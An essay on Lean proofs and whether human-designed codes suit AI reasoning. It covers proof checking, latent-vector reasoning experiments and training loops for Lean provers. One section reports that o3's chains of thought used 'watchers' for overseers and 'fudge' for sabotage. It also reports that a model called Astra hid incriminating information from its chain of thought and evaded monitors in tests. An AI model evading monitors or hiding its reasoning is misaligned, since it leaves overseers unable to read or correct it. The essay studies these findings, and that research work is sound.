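# Formal Proof Languages such as Lean as Designed Codes for AI Reasoning

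## Designed codes, learned codes and the Lean proof language

Lean is a computer language for writing mathematics. Its users state definitions, theorems and proofs in a form strict enough for a program to check every step. Leonardo de Moura launched the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, and the first version followed in June 2014, according to Lean's reference manual. Mathematicians and computer scientists used Lean before AI systems did. De Moura (2026) points out in his lecture slides, *Lean*, that every AI system that had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems with formal proofs had used Lean.

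AI models prove hard theorems in Lean, a language made by people. This record seems to conflict with the common expectation that a model reasons best in symbols whose meanings it has learned for itself, and that a language people made for people will suit it badly. How much it counts against that expectation depends on what kind of language Lean is and what the models do with it.

Most of these models are language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set the numbers by training the program to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it, and the model writes by repeating this prediction. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule rates each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. With Lean, the score can come directly from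 the proof checker. Freer and Subramanian (2026) call the checker's result an "unambiguous success criterion" in *Lean*, lecture notes from an MIT course.

### Kinds of code

A *code* is any system of symbols or states in which reasoning takes place or is recorded. Roman numerals, chess notation, English and the binary digits in a pocket calculator are all codes.

A *designed code* is one whose rules and meanings people fixed in advance. Examples include programming languages, Lean, and first-order logic, the logicians' notation for statements with "and", "not", "every" and "some". Anyone can look up what a symbol means, and it means the same thing for every user.

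A *learned code* comes without such a rulebook. Its meanings arise in training, because they help a model succeed. The obvious case is the long lists of numbers, or vectors, that a language model computes between reading a text and writing its next word. Nobody decided what the 300th number in the list should stand for, and a researcher who wants to know has to find out by experiment. (Reasoning that a model carries out in these vectors, without putting it into words, goes by the name of latent reasoning.)

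Ordinary language lies somewhere between designed and learned codes. Like a learned code, English was not designed, and its meanings developed through use because they helped speakers get things done. But millions of people share it, correct one another and write dictionaries, so a reader can understand an English sentence she has never seen before, which nobody can do with a model's vectors. The language of mathematics is closer to a designed code. Avigad (2021), in *The Design of Mathematical Language*, suggests treating it as a designed language even though it evolved, and describes it as more regimented than natural language and more expressive than conventional formal systems. A mathematician who writes "let *p* be an odd prime" is using English words under rules that mathematicians have tightened over centuries. Being designed is therefore a matter of degree, and Lean is near the designed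 end.

Any of these can serve as an *intermediate code*, the code used to get from the question to the answer. If a student gets a problem in English, solves it in algebra and replies in English, algebra is the intermediate code. A language model may get a theorem in Lean and return a proof in Lean, but do the work in between in its vectors or in an English chain of thought (the text a model writes on its way to an answer). Lean input and output therefore don't prove that the model used Lean as its intermediate code.

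### Frege's microscope

People built codes for strict reasoning long before any machine could check the results. In 1879, the German mathematician Gottlob Frege published *Begriffsschrift* ("concept-script"), which introduced a notation for logic. In the preface, he explains that he wanted to know how far arithmetic follows from logic alone, which meant keeping his chains of inference free of gaps. But the more complex the relations became, the less precisely he could express them in ordinary language, however unwieldy the sentences he was prepared to accept. So he devised a notation that left out everything without significance for inference. Its first purpose was to test whether a chain of inferences is valid and to expose any presupposition "that tries to sneak in unnoticed".

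Frege compared the notation to a microscope and ordinary language to the eye. The eye has far more uses and adapts far more readily to circumstances, but it is inadequate for scientific purposes that require sharp resolution. The microscope suits those purposes perfectly, but "that is just why it is useless for all others" (trans. Stefan Bauer-Mengelberg).

Frege asked his readers not to condemn the notation for being unsuited to other purposes. He conceded that the book contained no new truths, but he offered a better method of proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege*, the book was little understood and poorly received, which some scholars attribute partly to its two-dimensional layout.

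Frege also says in the preface that he used a single mode of inference to keep the foundations simple, and he recommends that anyone applying the notation abbreviate several steps of inference as one. Lean similarly has a small set of basic rules and many such abbreviations built on them.

### A small proof, line by line

Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. On paper the proof is one sentence. If *a* and *b* are even, then *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m* for some whole numbers *k* and *m*, so *a* + *b* = 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*), which is even. In Lean it can look like this:

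```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exists k + m
  omega
```

The top line defines evenness as Lean's official tutorial does. A number *n* is even when there exists (∃) some *k* with *n* = 2*k*. `Nat` is the type of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `Prop` marks `IsEven n` as a proposition, something that one can prove or refute. The next part is the *formal statement*, which is the claim written in the proof language with every term defined. It takes two numbers `a` and `b` and the hypotheses `ha`, that `a` is even, and `hb`, that `b` is even. Its conclusion is that `a + b` is even.

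After the word `by` come four *tactics*, commands that transform what remains to be proved. De Moura likens the activity to a game in which the player sees a board and makes moves. The board is the *goal state*, Lean's display of the available facts and of what is still open. Before any move it looks like this:

```
a b : Nat
ha : IsEven a
hb : IsEven b
⊢ IsEven (a + b)
```

The facts stand above the symbol ⊢ and the open claim stands after it.

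The hypothesis `ha` states that a suitable number exists without naming it. The line `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha` unpacks the hypothesis, naming the number `k` and the equation about it `hk`.

```
a b : Nat
hb : IsEven b
k : Nat
hk : a = 2 * k
⊢ IsEven (a + b)
```

`obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb` does the same for `b`.

```
a b k : Nat
hk : a = 2 * k
m : Nat
hm : b = 2 * m
⊢ IsEven (a + b)
```

The earlier lines only unpack the assumptions. The line `exists k + m` contains the one idea in the proof. The goal is to show that some number, doubled, gives `a + b`, and the way to do this is to produce such a number, which logicians call a witness. With `k + m` as the witness, only an equation remains to be proved.

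```
a b k : Nat
hk : a = 2 * k
m : Nat
hm : b = 2 * m
⊢ a + b = 2 * (k + m)
```

Lean would also have accepted `exists k + k` here. The open claim would then have been `a + b = 2 * (k + k)`, which does not follow from the facts, so the proof would have failed on the next line.

`omega` is an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic. It proves that the equation follows from `hk` and `hm`, and the display then shows that no goals remain. This one word replaces several small steps of rewriting and regrouping. According to the 2026 lecture *Introduction to Lean*, `omega` handles only linear arithmetic, so it cannot prove a goal that multiplies two variables together.

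The same theorem has many other Lean proofs. A getting-started guide from the Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB (2024)) proves it for the integers, using the definition of evenness from Lean's standard mathematics library, where a number is even if it equals *r* + *r* for some *r*. That proof takes six lines because it carries out the arithmetic by explicit rewriting. The guide then uses Lean's search command to find a one-line proof, which cites the library theorem that a sum of two integers is even exactly when both are even or neither is. The one-line proof is valid but contains no witness. ZIB prefers the longer version because a reader who did not already know why the theorem holds would learn little from the shorter one.

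### From source text to kernel

The lines an author types in Lean are the *source text*. Lean's *elaborator* expands them into a much more explicit object, the *proof term*, and a separate program runs the final check on the proof term.

In most programming languages, every expression has a type. For example, 3 is a number and "hello" is a piece of text. Lean extends this to mathematics by treating each proposition as a type and each proof of it as an expression of that type, called a proof term. To prove a theorem, one constructs an expression whose type is the theorem, and Lean checks the proof by confirming that the expression has that type.

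The elaborator unfolds abbreviations, runs the tactics and fills in whatever the author left implicit. Each open goal in the display corresponds to a hole in the unfinished term, as Lean's reference manual explains, and the tactics fill the holes. For the even-number proof the finished term has roughly this shape, with the word `arithmetic` standing in for the part that `omega` builds:

```lean
fun a b ha hb =>
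  Exists.elim ha (fun k hk =>
    Exists.elim hb (fun m hm =>
      Exists.intro (k + m) arithmetic))
```

Each `Exists.elim` does the job of an `obtain` line, and `Exists.intro` does the job of `exists`. The full term is much longer. When Lean's tutorial turns on the display of implicit parts, `0` becomes `@OfNat.ofNat Nat (nat_lit 0) (instOfNatNat (nat_lit 0))`, which spells out that this zero is a natural number and how Lean gets it from the numeral. An author never types this and rarely looks at it. As *Introduction to Lean* explains, even the full term refers to earlier theorems by name, and a large library would be unworkable if terms copied out their proofs instead.

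The *kernel* is the program that checks the finished term. It works through the expression and compares types. For instance, `Exists.intro (k + m)` requires a proof of `a + b = 2 * (k + m)` as its next ingredient, so the kernel works out the type of the ingredient supplied and checks whether it matches. The kernel does not search or guess because, according to Lean's manual, the elaborator must have settled all such questions beforehand. This keeps the kernel small. Freer and Subramanian put the standard version at about 8,000 lines of C++, and programmers have written independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself, so that one can check another.

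A text is *checkable* when a program can decide its validity in this way. This means only the kernel has to be correct. Tactics are large programs and may well contain mistakes, but a mistake in `omega` can at worst produce a confusing error message, because the kernel still checks whatever `omega` builds. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. If the definition had `3 * k` instead of `2 * k`, the same four lines would pass under the same name, but as a theorem about multiples of three.

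Almost everyone who writes Lean proofs builds on existing results, though the even-number proof uses almost none. Many of these results are in *Mathlib*, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, which people write and review together. Freer and Subramanian counted 266,437 theorems, 127,144 definitions and 772 contributors in March 2026, and *Introduction to Lean* gives about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions later in the year. Each project that adds its results to Mathlib makes later projects easier, because authors can cite those results by name. For example, an author can prove in two lines that there is a prime above any given number by citing Euclid's theorem from Mathlib.

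Opinions differ on how complete the library is. De Moura estimates that it needs fewer than 1,000 more definitions to cover modern research mathematics. Freer and Subramanian report that people who formalize recent results routinely have to build missing background before they can even state their theorem. A proof of de Finetti's theorem, a result in probability theory, took more than 43,000 lines of Lean because much of the necessary measure theory was missing. The two assessments are compatible, since one missing definition can require thousands of lines of supporting lemmas, but the second is a better guide to how much work a new project will take.

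### The cost of finding a proof and the cost of checking one

Checking a Lean proof is easier than writing one. The kernel checks a complete term by applying fixed rules, but the author has to come up with that term without a fixed rule for finding it.

A program could in principle find a proof by listing all possible texts in order of length and checking each until one passes. The four tactic lines above contain 60 characters, counting line breaks. With 100 possible characters, there are 10<sup>120</sup> texts of that length, so this method is hopeless even for a schoolbook exercise. Searching among sensible tactics instead of characters reduces the number of candidates enormously, but that number still grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If twenty tactics look plausible at every point and the proof takes ten, there are 20<sup>10</sup> sequences to consider, about ten trillion.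 Checking any one of them takes ten steps, and the work of checking a proof usually grows roughly in proportion to its length.

The difficulty is clearest in the choice of witness. `exists` accepts any number, so there are infinitely many options. The right choice in the even-number proof, `k + m`, is easy to see, but its counterpart in research mathematics may be a construction that took decades to find. Checking that construction once it is written down can still be routine.

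A failed search is also hard to interpret. Freer and Subramanian stress that whether a proof exists and whether it can be found are separate questions. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether a proof exists, and Lean's richer logic is no easier. Someone who has searched for a year without success may be looking for a proof that does not exist, or may just need more time.

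*Introduction to Lean* reports that recompiling the roughly 300,000 theorems of Mathlib from source, which includes checking their proofs, takes "hours on a laptop". If that means ten hours, each theorem takes about a tenth of a second on average. The kernel's checking accounts for only part of that time, because recompiling also reruns all the tactics. Hundreds of people worked for years to produce the same theorems.

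This gap makes an unreliable author acceptable. Freer and Subramanian compare a proof term to a certificate in cryptography, where a small trusted checker verifies the work of a prover whom nobody has to trust. The search for a proof can be arbitrarily complicated and error-prone. If a language model submits a thousand attempts and 999 are wrong, the kernel rejects those with little computation, and the one that passes is as valid as if a careful mathematician had written it.

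When a proof consists mainly of computation, even a very short proof term can take the kernel a lot of work to check. The tactic `decide` proves a claim by having the kernel run a calculation. Another tactic, `native_decide`, can do the same job up to 10,000 times as fast, but it relies on Lean's compiler, so the compiler must also be correct. Freer and Subramanian describe a project on the Noperthedron, a solid in which no hole can be cut that lets a copy of the same size pass through. The original proof divides a space of possibilities into about 18.7 million regions and checks each one. By March 2026 the project had formalized the continuous mathematics in Lean, and only the computation over the regions remained.

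## The claim that designed codes do not suit models

The expectation that a language made for people will suit models badly rests on an argument that rarely appears in full. Its parts are common in writing about chains of thought, and together they run as follows:

1. Training favours whatever internal steps raise the score.
2. The number of possible codes is vast, and a code that people designed is only one of them, chosen for human needs.
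3. Forcing a model to use that one code costs accuracy or computation.
4. A designed code will therefore do worse than a learned one, or its symbols will drift away from their intended meanings during training.

In reinforcement learning, the score often depends only on the final answer. When the answer is correct, training therefore makes everything the model wrote before it more likely, whether or not a person could follow it. A habit that helps a little, such as using one short word for a long phrase, can spread over thousands of updates. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares the chain of thought to scratch paper that the model writes in English only because its training data was in English.

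The space of possible codes is vast, but its size proves little by itself. There are 100!, or about 10<sup>158</sup>, ways to pair a hundred symbols with a hundred meanings, even without changing the grammar or adding a symbol. These pairings differ only in which symbols have swapped meanings. If "plus" and "minus" swapped meanings everywhere, the new code would be exactly as good as the old one for a learner who knew neither. For the argument to hold, some codes must also be much better for models than the human one, and training must be able to find them.

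The usual reason for thinking that designed codes do not suit models is limited bandwidth. A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes vectors in a series of layers, then uses the last vector to pick the next token. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes this step as lossy compression. A chain of *N* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* tokens can carry at most *N* log<sub>2</sub> *V* bits. For a vocabulary of about 130,000, a common size, that is 17 bits per token. If the model passes on vectors instead, the limit is *T* × *g* × *d* × *B* bits, for *T* steps of *g* vectors each, with *d* numbers per vector and *B* usable bits per number. The small model Llama-3.2-1B has vectors of 2,048 numbers, so even at one usable bit per number, a vector could carry 120 times as much information as a token.

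These figures are upper limits, and a wider channel helps only if the model learns to send something useful through it. The comparison also understates how much information is available to a model that reasons in text, because the model can still use the vectors it computed for earlier tokens at each layer. Only the path from the last layer back to the first has to go through a word.

Enforcement determines whether a poorly suited code makes reasoning harder for the model or its meanings drift. A model that writes Lean for the kernel cannot give `exists` its own meaning, because the kernel will apply the standard one. The model has to keep to the code despite any difficulty this causes. An English chain of thought has no such checker, so training can gradually change what its words mean.

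### Never, usually not, or not necessarily

The claim could mean that designed codes never suit models, that they usually do not, or only that a code's success with people does not guarantee success with models.

A single designed code that suits models refutes the claim that designed codes never suit them, but not the claim that they usually don't. Lean also wasn't picked at random from all designed codes. People discuss it because models have succeeded with it, and formal languages that models handle badly attract less attention. The claim that designed codes need not suit models only denies a guarantee, so it is compatible with any number of successes.

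The claim that designed codes never suit models was hard to defend even before Lean, because models had been writing useful programs in Python for years. The weaker claim, that designed codes usually do not suit models, is the one worth testing. One could test it by trying many codes on many tasks, or by working out which features make a code suitable and then checking how many designed codes have them. Lean can help with the second approach even though it is only one case.

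### Three senses of "suit"

Whether designed codes suit models depends on what "suit" means. The word could mean three things, and each needs a different test.

- *The model can write the code well.* The test is how often its texts are valid and do what the task asks.
- *Requiring the code improves results.* The test compares the same model on the same problems with the same amount of computation, once with the requirement and once without it.
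- *The model turns to the code unprompted.* The test is to leave the model free and see what it writes.

A code can suit a model because the model writes it well, reasons better in it, or chooses it without being told to, and one of these can be true without the others. Language models can write Roman numerals, but nobody would expect them to multiply better that way. A model might also reason better in a code that it never uses unless told to. When a model writes a Lean proof because the task requires one, this is evidence that it can write Lean well. It doesn't show whether the model would have found the idea more easily in another code or would have chosen Lean itself.

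A model could learn to write a designed code even if the four-step argument is correct. One premise of the argument is that requiring such a code does not improve results, and its prediction is that a model left to itself will drift away from the code. Evidence for the argument therefore has to come from comparing designed codes with freer alternatives.

### The interlingua in machine translation

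In machine translation, a learned code displaced designed ones. In the 1980s, several research groups built translation systems around an *interlingua*, a designed code for meaning that was meant to be independent of any language. One program analysed the source sentence into the interlingua, and another generated the target sentence from it. This design appealed to researchers because it needed fewer programs. Translating directly between *n* languages takes a separate system for each direction of each pair, or *n*(*n* − 1) in all, which is 90 for ten languages. An interlingua requires only *n* analysers and *n* generators, which is 20 programs. One Dutch project, Distributed Language Translation, used a modified form of Esperanto as its interlingua.

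The hard part of designing an interlingua was deciding in advance which distinctions it should make. Japanese has different everyday words for an older and a younger brother. If the interlingua has only one symbol for "brother", the Japanese generator lacks information it needs. If it has two, the English analyser has to choose between them, even though the English sentence may not indicate which brother is older. Adding languages brought in more such distinctions, and people had to write the rules for all of them. Interlinguas did best in narrow fields. Carnegie Mellon University's KANT system, for example, translated heavy machinery manuals written in deliberately restricted English.

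Around 1990, researchers at IBM began to estimate translation probabilities from large collections of translated text, without any designed code for meaning. In the 2010s, neural networks replaced this approach. They turn the source sentence into vectors and generate the translation from those. In 2016, Google researchers reported that a single network could translate between pairs of languages without training examples for those pairs. Sentences with the same meaning had similar vectors in different languages, and the researchers took this as a sign that the network had learned its own interlingua.

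So the idea of a common code for meaning survived, but statistical methods outperformed the designed versions. This counts against designed codes for the open-ended meanings of everyday language. It is weaker evidence about a language like Lean, because an interlingua had to represent every vague sentence anyone might write, and no program could check whether an analysis was correct. Statistical methods also outperformed hand-written rules for translating directly between languages, so the weakness may have been in the hand-written rules more than in the interlingua.

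### Drift in chains of thought

More direct evidence for the argument's first premise comes from models that reason in text but have some freedom in how they write it. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) studies models that switch between Chinese and English in the middle of a chain of thought, using 500 mathematics problems, each in both languages. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was tuned on human-written answers and human ratings, switched languages in 8.8% of its answers to the Chinese versions. QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model that had also undergone reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, switched in 77.4%. In another model, switching became more frequent as training went on. Among attempts at the same problem, the mixed ones scored better, so training reinforced them.

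Some of the switches have an obvious use. The English word "undefined" is one token for QwQ-32B-Preview, while each of the two Chinese equivalents takes two tokens and is more ambiguous in mathematics. When Li and colleagues blocked English words while the model answered the Chinese problems, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. However, the same restriction raised accuracy on fill-in questions from the Chinese university entrance examination, where the unrestricted model kept switching into English. A model's unprompted behavior is therefore an unreliable guide to what works best for it.

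The restriction applied only after training, and a model trained under it might have lost less. Some loss might still remain, since Li and colleagues cite a finding by the Chinese company DeepSeek that accuracy dropped when training rewarded its model DeepSeek-R1 for keeping to one language. But Chinese and English are human languages, not designed codes like Lean. The models had found a convenient mixture of existing languages, which is much less than inventing a new code. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that the mixture in the written reasoning mirrors the one in the model's internal representations, and that models mix languages more as tasks get harder.

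OpenAI's model o3 went further from ordinary language. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published excerpts from o3's chains of thought. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes one containing the words "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Some words seemed to have acquired stable new meanings, such as "watchers" for human overseers and "fudge" for sabotage. Others seemed to change meaning with context, and some combinations could not be interpreted at all.

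There are two explanations for o3's odd vocabulary. The essay's explanation is that the model was optimizing for its own convenience, and that plain English wastes tokens on redundancy. If so, the odd vocabulary is a better code for the model, and requiring plain English would make its reasoning less efficient. In the online discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post about chains of thought, one participant doubts this because an efficient code would be unlikely to repeat the same word several times in a row. On this view, o3's language drifted because nothing in training rewarded the model for staying close to human style. That would show that a code can lose its meanings when nothing enforces them, but not that the replacement works better. Researchers could help settle the question by replacing the odd words with plain paraphrases and measuring whether the model's answers get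 worse.

Whatever its cause, the drift was reversible. The essay reports that GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 became progressively more legible, which it takes as a sign of deliberate correction, and that the chains of thought of Anthropic's and Google's models remained largely plain English. It also explains that human languages drift slowly because changes that would stop listeners from understanding speakers don't survive. A chain of thought has no listener who must understand it, but a Lean proof must be accepted by the kernel, so drift is a much smaller threat to Lean than to an English chain of thought.

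### Reasoning in vectors

The most direct test of the argument is to let a model reason in a learned code and compare the results with reasoning in text. In ordinary generation, the model computes a vector *h*, uses it to pick a token, and feeds that token back in as the next input. In latent reasoning, the model feeds *h* back in instead, for several steps before generating text again. Since the model doesn't have to pick one token at each of these steps, a vector could in principle represent several possible continuations at once.

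*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares four latent reasoning methods with written reasoning. Coconut gradually replaces the written steps with vectors during training. CODI trains the model so that its final vector matches the one it would have reached by writing the steps out. SIM-CoT also requires that each vector can be decoded into the corresponding written step, and CoLaR trains each vector to match the average of several consecutive tokens. All four therefore learn their code with the help of human-readable solutions.

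One set of tasks consisted of school-level word problems. The other, called ProsQA, consisted of logic puzzles about made-up categories, with two possible answers each. To find out whether a model relied on its intermediate steps, Cui and colleagues also added strong random noise to the last step before the answer. For Llama-3.2-1B the accuracies were:

| Method | Word problems | Word problems, with noise | Logic puzzles | Logic puzzles, with noise |
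|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 61.7% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.4% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Coconut | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 60.9% |

On the word problems, written reasoning beat every latent method, except that with the older model GPT-2 the best latent method matched it at about 43.6%. On the logic puzzles, all four latent methods beat text with Llama, but three of them kept nearly the same accuracy when noise destroyed the last vector, and also when Cui and colleagues removed the latent steps altogether. These models had apparently found a shortcut from the question to the answer and didn't need the learned code.

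CoLaR is the exception, because without latent steps its accuracy on the puzzles fell to about the level of guessing. Its lead over written reasoning therefore does seem to come from the vectors. This is the best result for a learned code in the experiment, but with GPT-2 CoLaR did slightly worse than text on the puzzles, and with both models it was the weakest method on the word problems. The noise test is harder to interpret for written reasoning. Guessing between two answers would give about 50%, so a score of 0.4% suggests that the noise stopped the model from producing any sensible answer.

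The winning text on the word problems was probably not ordinary English either. The dataset, GSM8K-Aug, gives its worked solutions as formulas, and a second version gives the steps in English. Coconut's learned code worked better when it was trained from the formulas, a compact human notation, than from English. With GPT-2, Coconut reached 34.1% after training on the formulas and 24.9% after training on the English version. An improved training scheme raised these figures to 41.1% and 33.5%, which left most of the gap.

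Cui and colleagues also tested whether greater bandwidth brings an advantage. They fixed the first step of a GPT-2 model's reasoning, either as a vector or as text, and then sampled 100 written continuations. The continuations contained an average of 18.8 different next steps after a vector and 3.7 after text. At least one of the 100 final answers was correct for 82% of the problems after a vector and for 62% after text. But a majority vote among the answers was right about 44% of the time in both cases, and when five steps were fixed, it was right about four percentage points more often after text. The vectors kept more possibilities open, but the model did not reliably favour the correct one.

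This result favours learned codes more in theorem proving than it appears to, because when a checker can pick out the one correct attempt in a hundred, varied attempts are more useful than a good majority vote. A model could search in vectors and submit its finished proofs in Lean. The size of the advantage is uncertain, however, because the comparison always used the model's most likely choice for the first written step, which reduces variety.

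The models are small, and reasoning in text benefited from their training on human writing. The results rule out a general advantage of learned codes that would appear at any scale, but not one that appears in larger models or with better training methods. Even in small models, latent reasoning takes fewer generation steps. The argument's third premise allows the disadvantage of designed codes to be extra computation, and the vectors may well need less.

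Reasoning in text and reasoning in vectors also differ less than such experiments suggest, because a model that writes a chain of thought still computes vectors for every token. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes, as a working hypothesis, that the reasoning takes place mainly in these vectors and that the written chain is often an imperfect report of it. Its evidence includes cases where a model has settled on something internally before writing it down. If this is right, a designed code never replaces a model's learned code, so the practical question is whether adding one helps.

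### Documented and alleged changes in deployed models

In September 2026, the possibility of latent reasoning in a widely used model became a public controversy. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the performance of OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra, but would also make it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. The source called the technique *recurrent depth*, in which the model runs data through some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors that people cannot read.)

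OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains the comparison using a four-layer model. If the data pass through the two middle layers three times, they go through eight layers in total, as in an ordinary eight-layer model. Pachocki's account implies that Astra can do at most twice as much sequential work as GPT-4 before it has to produce a token.

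According to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026), the original report said that Astra made limited use of the technique and that its chain of thought should remain legible. Infobae also quotes Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models but was concerned about how much further OpenAI could take the technique. The essay *What is neuralese?*, written a day after the leak, points out that nobody had really demonstrated the theoretical benefits of replacing written reasoning with vectors. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, an article on events in October, treats the architectural change as a fact and says it seems to make the models more capable.

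OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports from OpenAI's own account that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evasion in some tests.

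None of this amounts to a deployed model abandoning human language for a learned code. A model that leaves something out of an English text hasn't changed what English words mean, and OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. If the allegation about recurrence is true, OpenAI found it worthwhile to have Astra do more work in vectors between words. That would support the view that learned codes are useful, but Astra still writes a chain of thought.

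### Human text and old notations

One reply to the argument is that some codes are easier for models to learn than others. Because their training starts with human text, reinforcement learning can easily find a code that resembles human writing, but it may not find a better one that is very different. Astral Codex Ten gives this as the reason developers don't simply let a model loop in vectors until it has solved a problem. Models know how to use a chain of thought partly because they have read how people think through problems in writing, and there is no comparable supply of examples of reasoning in vectors. The reply also fits the behavior of the models that mixed Chinese and English instead of inventing a language.

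The argument may not hold indefinitely, because it describes the effect of current training methods, and in experiments by Li and colleagues, more reinforcement learning led to more mixing. It also supports the use of English more strongly than the use of Lean, because training data contains vastly more English. Its support for Lean is indirect and comes from the large amounts of mathematics and computer code in the same data.

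Another reply is that people have been trying out notations for centuries and dropping the ones that worked badly, so a human design is not a random draw from countless possible ones, as the premise makes it sound. Later logicians kept Frege's logic but replaced his two-dimensional notation with symbols written on a single line, which go back largely to the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. For calculation, Europeans replaced Roman numerals with Hindu-Arabic ones, in which a few rules for single digits are enough to add and multiply numbers of any size. That advantage comes from the structure of arithmetic and has little to do with human eyes or hands, so a model can benefit from it too. Other features of notations, such as names that are easy to remember, serve specifically human needs, and the premise still applies to those.

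Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, go further and argue that natural language is what holds models back and that better-designed codes would extend their abilities. In their formalism, a language *L* turns a question *q* into a text *L*(*q*), the model *π* turns that text into another, and reversing *L* gives the answer. The aim is to choose the *L* that brings the whole process, *L*<sup>−1</sup>*πL*, closest to the correct mapping *f* from questions to answers, so the best code depends on the model. They assume that every candidate language expresses the questions and answers without loss. Results therefore differ because the model works better with some codes than others, whereas the bandwidth argument is about how much a code can carry.

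They rank free prose lowest and place Lean among the most sophisticated representations, because it turns a mathematical problem into something a program can verify. But they minimize over all possible languages, without favouring those that people have already designed. For future research, they propose formal languages that AI systems construct themselves.

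## How models learn to write Lean proofs

Whether models can write Lean well is the easiest of the three senses of "suit" to test, because a program can check the proofs. For years the main obstacle was that people had written very little formal mathematics for models to learn from, as Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains. Systems that worked in ordinary language had orders of magnitude more text, but they could produce plausible steps that were wrong. Mathlib is large by mathematicians' standards, but its 300,000 or so theorems are little training data for a language model. Developers got around the shortage by having models write proofs and training them on the ones that Lean accepted.

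### The training loop

A model that has never seen Lean would almost never produce a valid proof, so Lean would reject everything and the model would have nothing to learn from. Training therefore starts with human examples. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, describe a small prover whose data, code and trained model are all public. Its training begins with general mathematical text and moves on to human-written Lean proofs, including 92,927 from Mathlib that Kripner and Straka divided into single steps. Then comes a loop:

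1. Collect formal statements. People have written too few, so developers rely heavily on autoformalization, in which a model translates problems from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean.
2. Pick a statement and have the model attempt a proof, usually several times.
3. Run Lean on every attempt.
4. Adjust the model so that proofs like the accepted ones become more likely.
5. Move to harder statements as the model improves, and repeat.

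Statements mistranslated in step 1 can still be useful for training. If the translator drops the word "odd" from a theorem about odd primes, the resulting statement may be false, but the model can still learn something by proving that it is false. For this reason, developers often ask the model to prove or disprove each statement.

Step 4 needs a number for each attempt. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, build on a common method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of proofs of the same statement, and each proof gets a score *r* of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. The *advantage* of attempt *i* is

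*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*),

where mean(*r*) and std(*r*) are the average and the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes a text with a positive advantage more likely and a text with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the success gets +2.6 and each failure −0.4. A rare success therefore has a large effect. But if all eight attempts fail, none of them stands out from the average and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed.

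The choice of theorems to practice on matters. Kripner and Straka's program is less likely to pick a theorem that the model has never proved or has proved several times in a row. The model therefore practices mostly on theorems that it can prove sometimes. As it improves, these come to include theorems that it could not prove before.

### One success in a hundred attempts

Suppose each of a model's attempts at a theorem independently has a 1% chance of being correct. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one correct proof is about 63%. With 460 attempts, it is 99%. Lean identifies the correct proof, and the failed attempts only use up computing time.

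If a grader that accepted every correct proof and 5% of wrong ones replaced Lean, the share of accepted proofs that were correct would fall as problems got harder. If half of a model's attempts were correct, about 95% of the accepted proofs would be too. If only 1% were correct, the grader would accept, on average, one correct proof and about five wrong ones in every 100 attempts, so only about 17% of the accepted proofs would be correct. At a success rate of 0.1%, the share would be about 2%.

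In a training loop, the damage would build up because the model would learn from the accepted proofs. With five wrong proofs rewarded for every right one, it would mostly be practising mistakes that the grader misses. A sound checker lets a model learn from problems it nearly always fails to solve.

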